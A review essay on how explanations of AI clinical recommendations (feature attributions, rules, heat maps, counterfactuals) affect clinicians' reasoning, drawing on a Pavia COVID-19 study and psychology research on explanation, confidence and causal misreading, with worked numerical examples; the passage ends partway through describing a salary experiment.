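# Do explanations of AI recommendations change how clinicians reason?

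## What is explained to clinicians, and how its effect on reasoning is measured

Clinical decision support is software that helps doctors and nurses decide what to do for a particular patient. Older systems followed rules that experts had written. Many newer ones use machine learning. Developers fit a model to the records or images of earlier patients, and the model then uses a new patient's data to give the clinician a recommendation, which can be a diagnosis, a risk score or a suggested treatment.

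The models that predict best are often the hardest for people to follow. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, attributes this to millions of interacting parameters that even the developers cannot fully trace. Designers therefore often add an explanation, which here means anything on the screen intended to show why the model gave its output. Research on how to produce such explanations is called explainable AI. Finding out how explanations affect the clinicians who read them requires experiments with people.

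### One patient and several kinds of explanation

ALFABETO, a project in Pavia, Italy, built models that classify COVID-19 patients arriving at the emergency room as "Hospital" or "Home". In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed the models' output to ten clinicians from the same hospital. The models used data that an emergency doctor has within the hour: age and sex, breathing problems, two blood values, a list of existing diseases, and five numbers that software had extracted from the chest X-ray.

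One fictional patient with those inputs is a 74-year-old man with a cough, trouble breathing and high blood pressure. His C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, is 140 mg/L, and his white cell count is normal. The X-ray shows a cloudy area at the base of the right lung. The model puts the probability of "Hospital" at 78% and recommends admission. The physician on duty can admit him or send him home. The designers decide which explanation she sees next to the recommendation.

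A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the model's output. The common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players. The algorithm starts from the model's average output and adds the patient's actual values one at a time, in every possible order. Each input's share is the average change in the output when its value is added. For the man in Pavia, the display might start at 45% and reach 78% by adding 14 points for age, 12 for C-reactive protein, 10 for the cloudy lung and 6 for the trouble breathing, then subtracting 4 for the normal white cell count and 5 for the absence of heart disease.

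This averaging can hide interactions between inputs. Suppose a model gives 40% when it has neither age nor C-reactive protein, 50% when it has either one alone, and 80% when it has both. Age adds 10 points if it comes in first and 30 if it comes in second, so its average share is 20 points, and by symmetry C-reactive protein also gets 20. The physician sees two equal bars, but not that half of the 40-point increase appears only when an old patient also has a high C-reactive protein value. Ankolekar criticizes importance rankings more generally for showing which variables mattered but not how they interacted or why a particular threshold counted.

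The same information can take the form of a rule. AraucanaXAI, a method that Bergomi and colleagues also showed to their clinicians, generates artificial patients similar to the real one, fits a small decision tree to them, and turns the branch that the real patient falls on into a rule. For this patient, the rule might be "if C-reactive protein is above 90, age is above 65 and the lung is cloudy, then 'Hospital'". The rule shows the thresholds and how the features combine, but it holds only for patients much like him.

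A heat map is an overlay that marks the regions of an image that most influenced a model's output. GradCAM, a common method, takes the feature maps in a late layer of an image network, weights each by how strongly the output responds to it, and lays the sum over the image. ALFABETO's classifiers worked from numbers, but a model that analyzed the film directly might be accompanied by a heat map with a red patch over the base of the man's right lung. The patch would show where the model responded, but not whether it responded to pneumonia, an old scar or the edge of an electrode.

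Some systems explain a recommendation by retrieving similar cases. The physician might see three earlier patients with nearly the same values, two of whom the hospital had admitted. The usefulness of these cases depends on how the system defines "similar." If it compares patients only on its own inputs, and those leave out home circumstances, a patient who lives alone on the fourth floor can be a perfect match for one whose daughter is a nurse.

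A counterfactual explanation describes how the model's output would have changed if an input had been different. For example, if the C-reactive protein had been 60 and everything else the same, the model would have recommended "Home". This is the easiest kind of explanation to check, because anyone with access to the model can enter 60 and see whether it recommends "Home".

A written explanation, now usually generated by a language model, gives reasons in ordinary language. For this patient, it might be a short paragraph such as "Advanced age, marked inflammation and a new infiltrate together suggest a pneumonia likely to worsen, so admission is prudent." It would read like a colleague's note, but nothing guarantees that the text has any connection with the computation that produced the 78%.

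That worry applies, in different degrees, to every post hoc explanation, meaning one that software computes or writes after the model has produced its output. Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation identifies what produced the output, is hard to establish. Bergomi and colleagues checked whether each post hoc method agreed with the underlying model on the 50 cases in their study. SHAP agreed on all 50 and AraucanaXAI on 48. Such agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because SHAP's shares add up to the model's output by construction, and a rule can match the model's output for every patient while relying on inputs that the model hardly used.

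One way to avoid the problem is to use a model that people can inspect directly. The Pavia clinicians also saw one such model, a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables linked by probabilities. They rated it lowest of the three.

### Why the model, why the patient, and whether it is right

A physician who reads a model's recommendation to admit a patient may have three questions: why the model recommended admission, why the patient is ill, and whether admission is the right decision. People use "why" for both of the first two without noticing that they have switched questions, and a good answer to either can feel like an answer to the third.

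All these kinds of explanation describe the model. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research hub on causality in health-care AI, shows how easily a reader can take them as describing the patient. In its example, a system flags someone as being at risk of sepsis and lists low blood pressure as the leading factor. This means only that the model used low blood pressure to raise its score, and a model can use any correlation in its training data, including accidental ones. But a reader would naturally infer that sepsis had lowered the patient's blood pressure, which may or may not be true. Experiments have found that readers do interpret displayed features as causes.

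The post's other example shows that the three questions need separate answers. A model classifies brain scans for a type of cancer, and a tool called ReX finds a part of the image that is enough by itself to produce the model's classification. The model is right about two of the scans. On one, that part matches the tumour fairly well. On the other, it is the eyeball, so the model gave the correct output because of the eyeball, while the patient is ill because of a tumour elsewhere in the image.

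A radiologist who rejected the model's answer because the explanation highlighted the eyes would have rejected a correct diagnosis. She would still have learned that the model will probably fail on scans where the eyes look different. According to CHAI, this flaw is common enough in brain imaging that developers began removing eyes and skulls from the images before training. An odd explanation is fair evidence of how a model will perform across many future patients, but much weaker evidence of whether it is right about the current one.

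The opposite case is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. The cloudy area in the lung of the man in Pavia might be a scar, visible on a film from six years ago, and his C-reactive protein might be high because of gout. The model has no input for either fact, so its explanation would still list age, inflammation and the lung, as a sensible physician would, but its recommendation would be wrong. His physician would need to see the old film or examine his foot to discover the error.

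In ALFABETO, the correct answer for each patient is whether the hospital admitted them during the pandemic. A model can therefore be marked wrong for disagreeing with a decision that was poor, or that had more to do with the number of free beds than with the patient's condition. Most studies of medical AI need a reference answer like this, and its quality limits what their accuracy figures can mean.

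CHAI also distinguishes causal explanations from attributions. ReX makes a causal claim about the model, that a given region is sufficient for the classification. SHAP gives an attribution, which CHAI advises readers not to interpret causally, even about the model. Any causal claim from either method is limited to the model's output and does not extend to the patient's body.

### What people expect an explanation to do

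The demand for explanations comes partly from clinicians' responsibility for their decisions. CHAI points out that clinicians who act on a model's output still face the legal consequences if the decision is wrong, and they understandably want a way to judge when to rely on it. They also have to explain results to patients. Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose system has marked a lung nodule as 87% likely to be malignant and supplied a heat map. When her patient asks why the computer thinks it's cancer, she realises that neither the score nor the heat map gives her a reason she can pass on.

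In *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) review what philosophers of medicine expect of a medical explanation. It should guide action, justify interventions, support trust and help clinicians, patients and institutions communicate. Mattioli and Pelillo don't think one form of explanation can do all of this. An emergency physician looks for an immediate cause that she can change in the next hour, while preventive medicine considers diet, habits and inherited risk. They conclude that a feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but that justifying an intervention requires a counterfactual or an account of the mechanism.

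The second half of that advice needs caution because a counterfactual explanation usually describes only what would change the model's output. For the fictional man, a C-reactive protein of 60 would have changed "Hospital" to "Home", but a drug that lowers his C-reactive protein would not necessarily make it safe to send him home. The counterfactual justifies a treatment only if the model has learned what the treatment does, and fitting a classifier to past admissions does not require it to learn that. Mattioli and Pelillo also note that the philosopher Alex London disagrees with the whole demand. He holds that medicine has long relied on well-tested associations without knowing the mechanism and should put accuracy first.

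Part of this expectation is law in the European Union. The AI Act's transparency clause (current wording on the European Commission's *Article 13* page) requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for those who deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It requires information relevant to explaining an output only "where applicable". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of this duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Those products still include medical devices, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only once their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

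The law does not prescribe a heat map or a list of features. Bergomi and colleagues write that any AI system in clinical practice will have to explain its reasoning process to users, but Article 13 does not go that far. The details may also change again, since the Commission has proposed a revision of the medical-device rules that, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, would make those rules the primary framework for such products. The word "appropriately" in Article 13 is important for the question of reasoning, because a hospital could meet every documentation requirement and still have physicians who accept the model's incorrect recommendations along with its correct ones.

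### Testing an explanation as one would test a treatment

Researchers can measure the effect of an explanation with a randomized trial, as they would for a drug. One group of clinicians gets only the AI's recommendation, while another gets the same recommendation for the same patients with an explanation added. If the clinicians are randomly assigned and the groups are large enough, a difference in their decisions is the effect of the explanation.

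Researchers who want to test explanations can easily test the whole tool instead, by comparing clinicians who have no AI with clinicians who have both a recommendation and an explanation, such as a heat map. If the second group does better, the recommendation may account for all of the improvement. That comparison might be enough for a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, but it can't show how the explanation affects reasoning.

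In the Pavia study, ten clinicians, five from infectious diseases and five from emergency medicine, each judged ten patients. They saw every recommendation together with all three explanations. The researchers had picked the cases so that the prediction was right for five patients and wrong for five. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, which is high given that half were wrong and the clinicians knew that some were. Bergomi and colleagues read this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, and suggest that explanations may promote it. But no clinicians saw the predictions ("Hospital" or "Home") without the explanations, so it is unknown whether the explanations raised or lowered agreement.

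The order of the cases adds another complication. All five correct predictions came before the five wrong ones, so that early mistakes would not make the clinicians distrust the method. Some of the later agreement may therefore be a habit formed on the earlier cases. The researchers recommend that future studies record the clinician's decision before and after each explanation. That would also distinguish physicians who changed their minds to match the model from those who would have admitted the man anyway, since the 86% includes both.

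Having settled the comparison, a researcher has to decide what to compare. These are the main outcomes, as they would apply to the patients in Pavia:

- Agreement is how often the clinician's final decision matches the recommendation.
- Accuracy is how often the final decision matches the reference answer.
- Confidence is how sure the clinician reports being. It means little until one sets it beside accuracy, since an explanation that makes people surer of their wrong answers has done harm.
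- Discernment is how much more often the clinician follows right recommendations than wrong ones.
- Causal belief is what the clinician takes to be driving the illness. A study can ask her to weigh the factors herself, or to predict what would happen if one of them changed.
- Later unaided performance is how well she judges new patients after the researchers take the model away.

An explanation can affect a physician's immediate decisions, her later unaided performance and her beliefs in different ways. It might make her more accurate today but leave her worse on her own next year. It might also teach her a false belief about C-reactive protein without changing which patients she admits that week.

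The list omits ratings of trust, clarity and usefulness because they are poor evidence about reasoning, though they are easy to collect and designers have good reason to want them. The Pavia data, though small, show the problem. The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 for how easy it was to understand and how much it helped them decide. The two ratings mostly rose and fell together, and SHAP scored highest on both. Two of the ten clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and each spent an average of about 17 seconds on a SHAP display, against more than 30 on the AraucanaXAI tree. Both agreed with nine of the ten predictions. Five of the predictions were wrong, so each clinician accepted at least four wrong ones after seeing the explanations.

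Clinicians' stated attitudes to AI were no better a guide to how often they agreed with it. The two who said they were sceptical of AI also agreed with 90% of the predictions, while the three who said they were familiar with it had the lowest agreement, between 70% and 80%. These groups are too small to support conclusions about sceptics in general, but the results are a reason not to treat self-reported trust as a measure of behaviour. Ratings of the explanations also depended heavily on the rater. A pair of clinicians rated each case, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on how good the explanations were. The emergency physician who thought aloud liked the tree because it resembled the flowcharts he already used mentally. That is a sound reason to prefer a display, but it has no bearing on whether the branch he was reading led to the right answer.

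Mattioli and Pelillo object on principle to evaluations that equate trust with satisfaction or with how plausible an explanation seems, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation produces misplaced confidence. In practice, an explanation that made people trust right and wrong outputs equally would score very well on a trust questionnaire.

### Discernment, with numbers

Agreement with the AI has a similar defect as a measure, but it is harder to notice because agreeing more often with a reasonably accurate model does produce more correct decisions. Researchers can see the defect only by measuring agreement separately for correct and incorrect recommendations.

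Two kinds of error are possible. Overreliance is following a recommendation that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Discernment combines them:

discernment = P(follow | model right) − P(follow | model wrong)

A clinician who follows every right recommendation and no wrong one scores 100 points. A clinician who follows every recommendation, follows none, or decides by coin toss scores zero.

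In an invented example, a model makes a yes-or-no recommendation, such as "Hospital" or "Home", in 1,000 cases and is right in 800. Without an explanation, users follow it in 70% of the cases where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong. Because there are only two options, users are correct both when they follow a right recommendation (560 cases) and when they reject a wrong one (100 cases), which makes them correct in 66% of cases. Explanation A raises both rates by ten points, to 80% and 60%. Explanation B raises the rate to 75% where the model is right and lowers it to 40% where the model is wrong.

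| | Follow when right | Follow when wrong | Agreement (model right in 80%) | Discernment | Correct (model right in 80%) | Correct (model right in 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 70% | 50% | 66% | 20 points | 66% | 60% |
| With explanation A | 80% | 60% | 76% | 20 points | 72% | 60% |
| With explanation B | 75% | 40% | 68% | 35 points | 72% | 67.5% |

Reporting only accuracy would make A and B look equally good, at 72%, while reporting only agreement would make A look better, with a gain of ten points against two. But A does not help users tell good recommendations from bad ones. Its users accept recommendations more often, which raises their accuracy because the model is usually right. They catch only 80 of the model's 200 mistakes, compared with 100 for users with no explanation and 120 for users of B.

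The difference comes into the open when the model gets worse. If *p* is the share of cases in which the model is right, *a* the rate of following when it is right and *b* the rate when it is wrong, then

share correct = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

A adds ten points to both *a* and *b*, so its gain over the recommendation alone is 0.1 × (2*p* − 1). That is six points when the model is right in 80% of cases and zero when it is right in 50%; below 50%, A does harm. B's gain is 0.1 − 0.05*p*, which rises as the model's accuracy falls, from six points at 80% to seven and a half at 50%. Accuracy can fall without any change to the model's code, for instance when a hospital with different patients or a different scanner adopts it.

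If the model is right in 90% of cases, A gains eight points and B only five and a half. With the original model, users who accepted every recommendation would be correct 80% of the time, more often than users shown either explanation, even though their discernment would be zero. B's users catch 120 mistakes, but they also reject 200 correct recommendations. Discernment is therefore no substitute for accuracy, and a hospital that could be certain its model was right 80% of the time would have an argument for telling its physicians to accept every recommendation. But few hospitals can be certain of that, and the usual reason for keeping a clinician in charge is that she will notice when the model is wrong, which discernment measures.

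Discernment gives the same weight to sending home a patient who needed admission as to admitting one who didn't. When there are twenty possible diagnoses instead of two options, a clinician can reject a wrong recommendation and still choose the wrong diagnosis, so the accuracy formula no longer holds. Discernment also doesn't show how a clinician told good recommendations from bad ones. She may have used the explanation or just looked at the patient.

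The Pavia study did not report discernment, but its design makes it possible to calculate an upper bound. The ten clinicians gave 100 judgements, 50 on right predictions and 50 on wrong ones, and agreed in 86. Even if they agreed with all 50 right predictions, they must also have agreed with 36 of the wrong ones, or 72%. Their discernment was therefore at most 28 percentage points. At most 64 of their judgements matched what the hospital had done, compared with 50 if they had accepted every prediction.

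## How giving or receiving an explanation changes judgement

Psychologists studied how explanations affect people's judgement long before explanations accompanied AI output, with mixed results. In some experiments, people who explained something learned more from it. In others, they became more confident in a claim without learning anything that supported it. The effect seems to depend a lot on whether people produced the explanation or were given it, and whether it covered one possible answer or several. The physician in Pavia who reads why a model recommends admission is in the less promising situation on both counts, because she did not work out the reasons herself and they mostly favour one answer.

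### Explaining a case to oneself

Self-explanation is a study technique in which learners explain the material to themselves. Chamberland, St-Onge and colleagues (2011) tested it in *The influence of medical students' self-explanations on diagnostic performance*. Two groups of medical students practised on clinical cases, and one group explained the cases to themselves while solving them. These students received minimal instructions and no feedback on whether their explanations were right. A week later, both groups diagnosed 12 new, harder cases.

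The groups did equally well during practice. On the later test, the students who had explained did better, but only on the less familiar topic. Chance alone would produce a difference between topics that large in about 2% of experiments (reported F(1, 34) = 6.18, which implies 36 students).

The students therefore benefited from explanations that no one had checked, which suggests that producing the explanations helped them. Chamberland and Mamede later found that students made more biomedical inferences, or inferences from how the body works, when they explained unfamiliar cases. The researchers think this helps students connect their knowledge of biology with what they see in patients.

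Other people's explanations helped less. In *Does medical students' diagnostic performance improve by observing examples of self-explanation*, Chamberland, Mamede and colleagues (2014) tested whether observing a peer or an expert explain a case helped students. The three groups did not differ on cases that required them to transfer what they had learned. In another experiment, Chamberland and Mamede had students explain cases themselves, then gave them residents' explanations and prompts for working through those explanations. These students diagnosed new cases more accurately than the control group (p = 0.011). The researchers concluded that examples are useful, but students have to process them actively to learn from them.

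The benefit of self-explanation isn't very robust. *The effect of self-explanation of pathophysiological mechanisms* reports an experiment in which 39 fourth-year students practised on six cases of jaundice and chest pain and took a test a week later. Those who explained the mechanisms did not do significantly better (p = 0.10), but with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain. *Teaching clinical reasoning through hypothetico-deduction is (slightly) better than self-explanation* compares self-explanation with a method in which students propose diagnoses early and test them as more information arrives. Students worked in groups of about six. The researchers had expected self-explanation to work better, but the other method did slightly better. That method also makes students explain, but it makes them consider more than one diagnosis.

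### Arguing for one answer

Explaining a claim that may be false can do harm. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe an early demonstration by Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients, then wrote down why a patient might later have done something specific, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but explaining it still made them judge it more likely.

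Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. He argues that they temporarily assume the hypothesis is true and ask how well it could account for the evidence. This leads them to interpret the evidence in light of that hypothesis and look less for evidence that would favour another one. For example, a physician who assumes pneumonia and asks whether it could produce a C-reactive protein of 140 will answer yes, but she might also have answered yes if she had started from gout.

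On an older account, people who have just thought of arguments for one outcome recall those arguments more easily than any others and take the ease as a sign that the outcome is likely. On either account, confidence rises whether or not the hypothesis is true. Hirt and Markman cite an experiment in which people remained more confident a week later in theories they had explained.

Sieck (1999) found that giving reasons for a judgement can make people less discerning, which is worse than making them overconfident. Participants judged how well pairs of stories matched, where some pairs were alike only on the surface and others shared a deeper analogy. People who gave reasons rated the matches as sounder than a control group did, and they became worse at telling surface similarity from real analogy. People who only wrote down what they remembered of the stories also gave higher ratings, so writing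 about the material may be enough to inflate them. But the poorer discrimination came with giving reasons, and it resembles a loss of discernment in a clinician.

All these participants produced their own explanations. Koehler argues that any task in which people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it, which implies that reading an explanation should have the same effect. Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently shown this effect in people who receive an explanation, but one of the three works they cite is Koehler's review, which covers people who generated explanations or imagined scenarios. The effect on readers is plausible but needs separate evidence.

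### Arguing for several answers

The usual remedy is to make people explain how a different answer could be right. *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues, 1988) is one of the best-known tests of this remedy in a clinical profession. It studied the tendency of people who know an outcome to exaggerate how well they could have predicted it. Of the 194 neuropsychologists who took part, some read a case history and estimated the probability of three diagnoses. Others read the same history but were also told which diagnosis was supposedly correct, and each of three groups was told a different one. Some of those who were told an answer also had to give a reason why each of the three diagnoses might be true.

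In their review of hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs (2012) report that giving these reasons reduced the bias but did not remove it, so the original paper's title overstates the result. They also mistakenly call the participants, who were neuropsychologists, physicians. The bias may also have been smaller to begin with than its fame suggests. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17.

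Seeing a recommendation can put a clinician in a similar position to knowing the outcome, although the recommendation may be wrong. Once the physician in Pavia has seen "Hospital", she may find it hard to say what she would have thought of the patient otherwise.

Considering the other side also reduces ordinary overconfidence. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) cite earlier studies in which people who were absolutely certain of an answer were wrong about 20% of the time. They had people list reasons for and against an answer, which Hirt and Markman count among the techniques that reduced overconfidence. Sieck (2007) found in two experiments that people were also less overconfident when they evaluated each option independently. This fits the idea that people fix on one option early and judge everything else in relation to it.

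Considering an alternative can reduce bias even if it isn't the opposite of the first answer. Hirt and Markman had participants explain one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event that could turn out in more than two ways. Explaining any plausible second outcome made their judgements less biased and led them to think of further outcomes that nobody had asked them to explain. An implausible second outcome helped less, so an alternative that no sensible doctor would consider probably won't be enough.

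The order of explanations also matters. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes an experiment by Anderson in which participants saw made-up data on firefighters' appetite for risk and their job performance. Participants explained why the two might be positively or negatively related, then learned that the data were fictitious. They still believed in a stronger relationship than people who had explained nothing. Writing a second explanation, for the opposite relationship, reduced this bias, but the first explanation still had more influence. Anderson also had some people explain both possibilities before they saw any data. This reduced the bias in their final judgements as much as writing the second explanation afterwards, and it made more than one theory seem plausible from the start.

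Considering more alternatives can have drawbacks. Roese and Vohs recommend no more than two or three, because people who struggle to think of a fifth reason may take the struggle as a sign that the alternative is far-fetched. In Litchfield and Fan's experiments, which used a case of employee theft, people who wrote several explanations were more willing to wait and look for information, but having several good explanations could also make them feel that they needed no more data.

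Less biased reasoning is not necessarily more accurate. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) tested short and long versions of a procedure in which students generate alternative diagnoses and gather evidence for and against them before deciding. Neither version made the students more accurate. Considering alternatives may stop someone from being too sure of a wrong diagnosis, but finding the right one still requires knowledge.

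### The feeling of having understood

People are poor judges of whether they understand how something works. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

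Other researchers have since reported the illusion in experts, and *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) studied it in 48 children from each of three school grades. The cause of the drop in the ratings is less clear. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) found that explaining one phenomenon also exposes the illusion about an unrelated one. Someone who fails to explain a zipper may therefore become more modest in general, without finding any particular gap in her knowledge of can openers.

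*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that when people are asked how a device works, they answer an easier question, which is how to operate it. A physician could do the same with a risk model. She knows to consider admission when the score is high, and she may mistake this for knowing how the model produced the score.

Rozenblit and Keil's original experiment shows only that people overrate their understanding and that trying to explain corrects this. It does not show that reading an explanation makes the illusion worse, because participants gave their first, inflated ratings before they had read anything. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* cites the experiment when arguing that explanatory videos worsen the illusion in people who watch them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* proposes that the illusion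 could grow when people believe that a source, including an AI system, has given them a deep explanation when it is shallow. This is a reasonable but unproven hypothesis about clinical AI.

### One disease or two

People also prefer explanations with a single cause. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked university students to act as doctors for aliens. One alien had two symptoms, which could be explained either by one disease that causes both or by two diseases that each cause one. When the students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the more satisfying explanation.

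That may be perfectly sensible. If the three diseases are equally common and none affects most of the population, one disease is more likely than two at once. In the next experiment Lombrozo therefore gave 144 students the numbers. In one version, 50 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, 268 had Morad's disease and 280 had a Humel infection. If the last two are independent, the number of aliens with both is

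268 × 280 / 750 ≈ 100

so the pair is twice as likely as the single disease. In the most extreme version, 610 and 620 aliens had the last two diseases, which makes the pair ten times as likely as Tritchet's syndrome. More than a third of the students who saw those numbers still chose Tritchet's syndrome.

Fewer students chose the single disease as the pair became more likely, but as a group they chose as though they had started out believing the single disease was about four times as likely as the pair. Trouble with arithmetic wasn't the main reason for this preference, since 69% solved a separate problem that required a joint probability, and whether they solved it was almost unrelated to which explanation they chose.

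Lombrozo had asked students for the most *satisfying* explanation, which they could choose without believing it. But about half justified their choice by saying it was more probable. In a third experiment, students saw the aliens' test results one screen at a time and later estimated how common each disease was. Those who had chosen a simple but unlikely explanation overestimated how common its cause was. Their choice had distorted their view of the evidence, which would be more worrying in a doctor than a preference for simple explanations.

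Later work found limits to this effect. Lombrozo herself found that people could overcome the preference when the numbers made the complex explanation clearly more likely. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, reports that the preference was strongest in problems like Treda's, where one or two causes account for two separate effects. It was modest when two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and it reversed under another causal structure. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, point out that simple explanations generally start out more probable but often fit the data less well than complex ones.

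Diagnosis often involves choosing between one cause and several, which favours the simple answer. For the man in Pavia, pneumonia alone would explain both the cloudy lung and the high C-reactive protein, while the alternative requires both an old scar and gout.

### What a clinician should do, if these findings carry over

None of these experiments used a medical model, and many of the participants were students. Applying the findings to the emergency room in Pavia would still lead to some fairly definite predictions.

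Physicians will probably accept a recommendation more often when they see reasons for it, whether the model is right or wrong, because in either case they start by asking how well the evidence fits the model's answer. They may not get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They will probably also become more confident, including about the patients they get wrong, and fluent written reasons might raise their confidence more than a bar chart would.

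The clinician will probably also overestimate how well she understands the model. A questionnaire given straight after she reads the explanation would record that overestimate. If the researchers first asked her to write down how the model got from age, C-reactive protein and the X-ray to 78%, she would probably rate her understanding lower.

An explanation that attributes all of a patient's symptoms and findings to one disease will probably persuade a clinician more than the evidence warrants. She might also misjudge how common that disease is among her patients.

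Reading a model's reasons should teach a clinician little that she can use when she works without the model. She would learn more by explaining cases herself, for example with an interface that prompts her to enter her reasoning before it shows the recommendation. The gain should be largest for diseases she seldom sees, so a trainee has more to gain than a specialist.

Giving a clinician reasons for two or three plausible diagnoses, rather than one, should lower her confidence and make her less likely to follow a wrong recommendation, especially if she considers them before she sees the model's recommendation. She may also reject more recommendations that are right. The model in Pavia could not have suggested gout, but if Hirt and Markman are right that considering one plausible alternative leads people to think of others, even an incomplete list might have led the doctor to take off the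 patient's sock.

These predictions leave out designers' main hope for explanations, which is that a clinician will spot a mistake in one. If the model's reasons include something she can check and knows to be false, she has grounds for doubt that the recommendation alone did not give her. The experiments on confidence provide little evidence about this, since they were about explaining a possibility, not finding a flaw in someone else's reasons. An explanation could therefore improve discernment when the model's error is visible in it, but not in a case like the scar and the gout, where it isn't.

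Experience may not protect an emergency physician from hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less of it in people who were familiar with the task, but Roese and Vohs cite a later and larger meta-analysis that found no relation with expertise. Roese and Vohs think expertise helps where people get clear and frequent feedback on their judgements. A physician who never hears what happened to the patients she sent home gets little such feedback.

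## When a model's reasons are taken for causes

An accurate explanation of a model can still give a clinician a false belief about her patient. This happens most easily when an input predicts an outcome without causing it and she takes it for a cause. The mistake is most dangerous when the input is a treatment, because she can act on the mistake by stopping the treatment.

### A drug that predicts death

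Suppose the hospital admits the man in Pavia, and another model on the ward estimates his risk of dying within 30 days. One of its inputs is whether he is getting a steroid. The ward's doctors aren't sure how much the steroid helps, and they give it mostly to patients who are getting worse. These invented figures describe the 1,000 earlier patients whose records the developers used:

| | Died, with steroid | Died, without steroid |
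|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 80 of 160 (50%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Less ill | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 38 of 760 (5%) |
| All patients | 81 of 200 (40.5%) | 68 of 800 (8.5%) |

Patients on the steroid died less often, both among the gravely ill and among the less ill. But across all patients, those on the steroid died almost five times as often as those not on it, because most of them were gravely ill to begin with. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication because the doctor's reason for giving the drug is also a reason the patient may die. If the patients within each row were otherwise alike, the steroid saved 41 lives, since 149 of the 1,000 died and 190 would have died without it.

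Suppose the records contain no usable measure of how ill each patient was, because the doctors judged that at the bedside. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the steroid is the model's only input. The model can then learn only the bottom row, so it predicts a risk of 40.5% for anyone on the steroid and 8.5% for everyone else. These predictions can help a hospital decide which patients to watch. The steroid is a good marker of danger because doctors prescribed it when they were worried about a patient.

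A feature attribution for the man, who is on the steroid, starts from the model's average output of 14.9% and adds 25.6 points for the drug. The long bar beside "steroid" means that the model's estimate is higher because he is on the drug. A reader could easily take it to mean that his risk is higher because he is on the drug. A fuller display would also include bars for age and inflammation, and together the bars would look like a list of things that are wrong with him.

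A counterfactual explanation for the same output would be "If the patient had not been on the steroid, the predicted risk would have been 8.5%." This is true of the model, but it also describes a change the physician can make. If she stops the steroid, she may expect his risk of death to fall by 32 percentage points. If he is gravely ill, it will instead rise from 50% to 75%.

A model that also had a good measure of severity would give 50% for a gravely ill man on the steroid and 75% for the same man without it, so its counterfactual would get the direction of the steroid's effect right. The physician can't tell from the wording which kind of model she has. Even a model that includes severity may not make full use of it. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, point out that regularisation, a penalty that keeps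 a model simple, can shrink the influence of a real cause or remove it.

A doctor who has no firm opinion about a treatment like this steroid could stop it because a bar chart put it at the top. Few doctors would stop a drug for that reason if they knew it was keeping the patient alive.

### The pull of "if"

People use counterfactuals to think about causes in ordinary life, so they have some reason to read counterfactual explanations as claims about causes. Tešić and Hahn describe an experiment about a runner with a sprained ankle who takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if she could have taken one without that side effect than if the alternative would also have made her tired. They judge the cause by imagining what would have happened otherwise, and a counterfactual explanation gives them that kind of comparison.

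Technical writers encourage the same reading. The review *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* says that counterfactual explanations give actionable insights that may influence future outcomes, and that when "biologically meaningful" they may help clinicians prioritise treatments. That condition matters because the usual algorithm only searches for the smallest change to the inputs that produces a different output. In the steroid example, that change is to take away the drug.

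### Should Tom buy an office plant?

Tešić and Hahn ran two online experiments with 364 adults in the UK and Ireland to test whether counterfactual explanations change people's causal beliefs. The participants were lay people, not clinicians, and the subject was salaries.

In the first experiment, 93 participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted to earn more. They considered nine factors one at a time. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise salary. An office plant is largely unrelated to salary, and a penthouse apartment is more likely a result of a high salary than a cause.

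A control group heard nothing about AI. Another group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The last group got the same prediction and a counterfactual for every factor. For example, they read that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned a plant.

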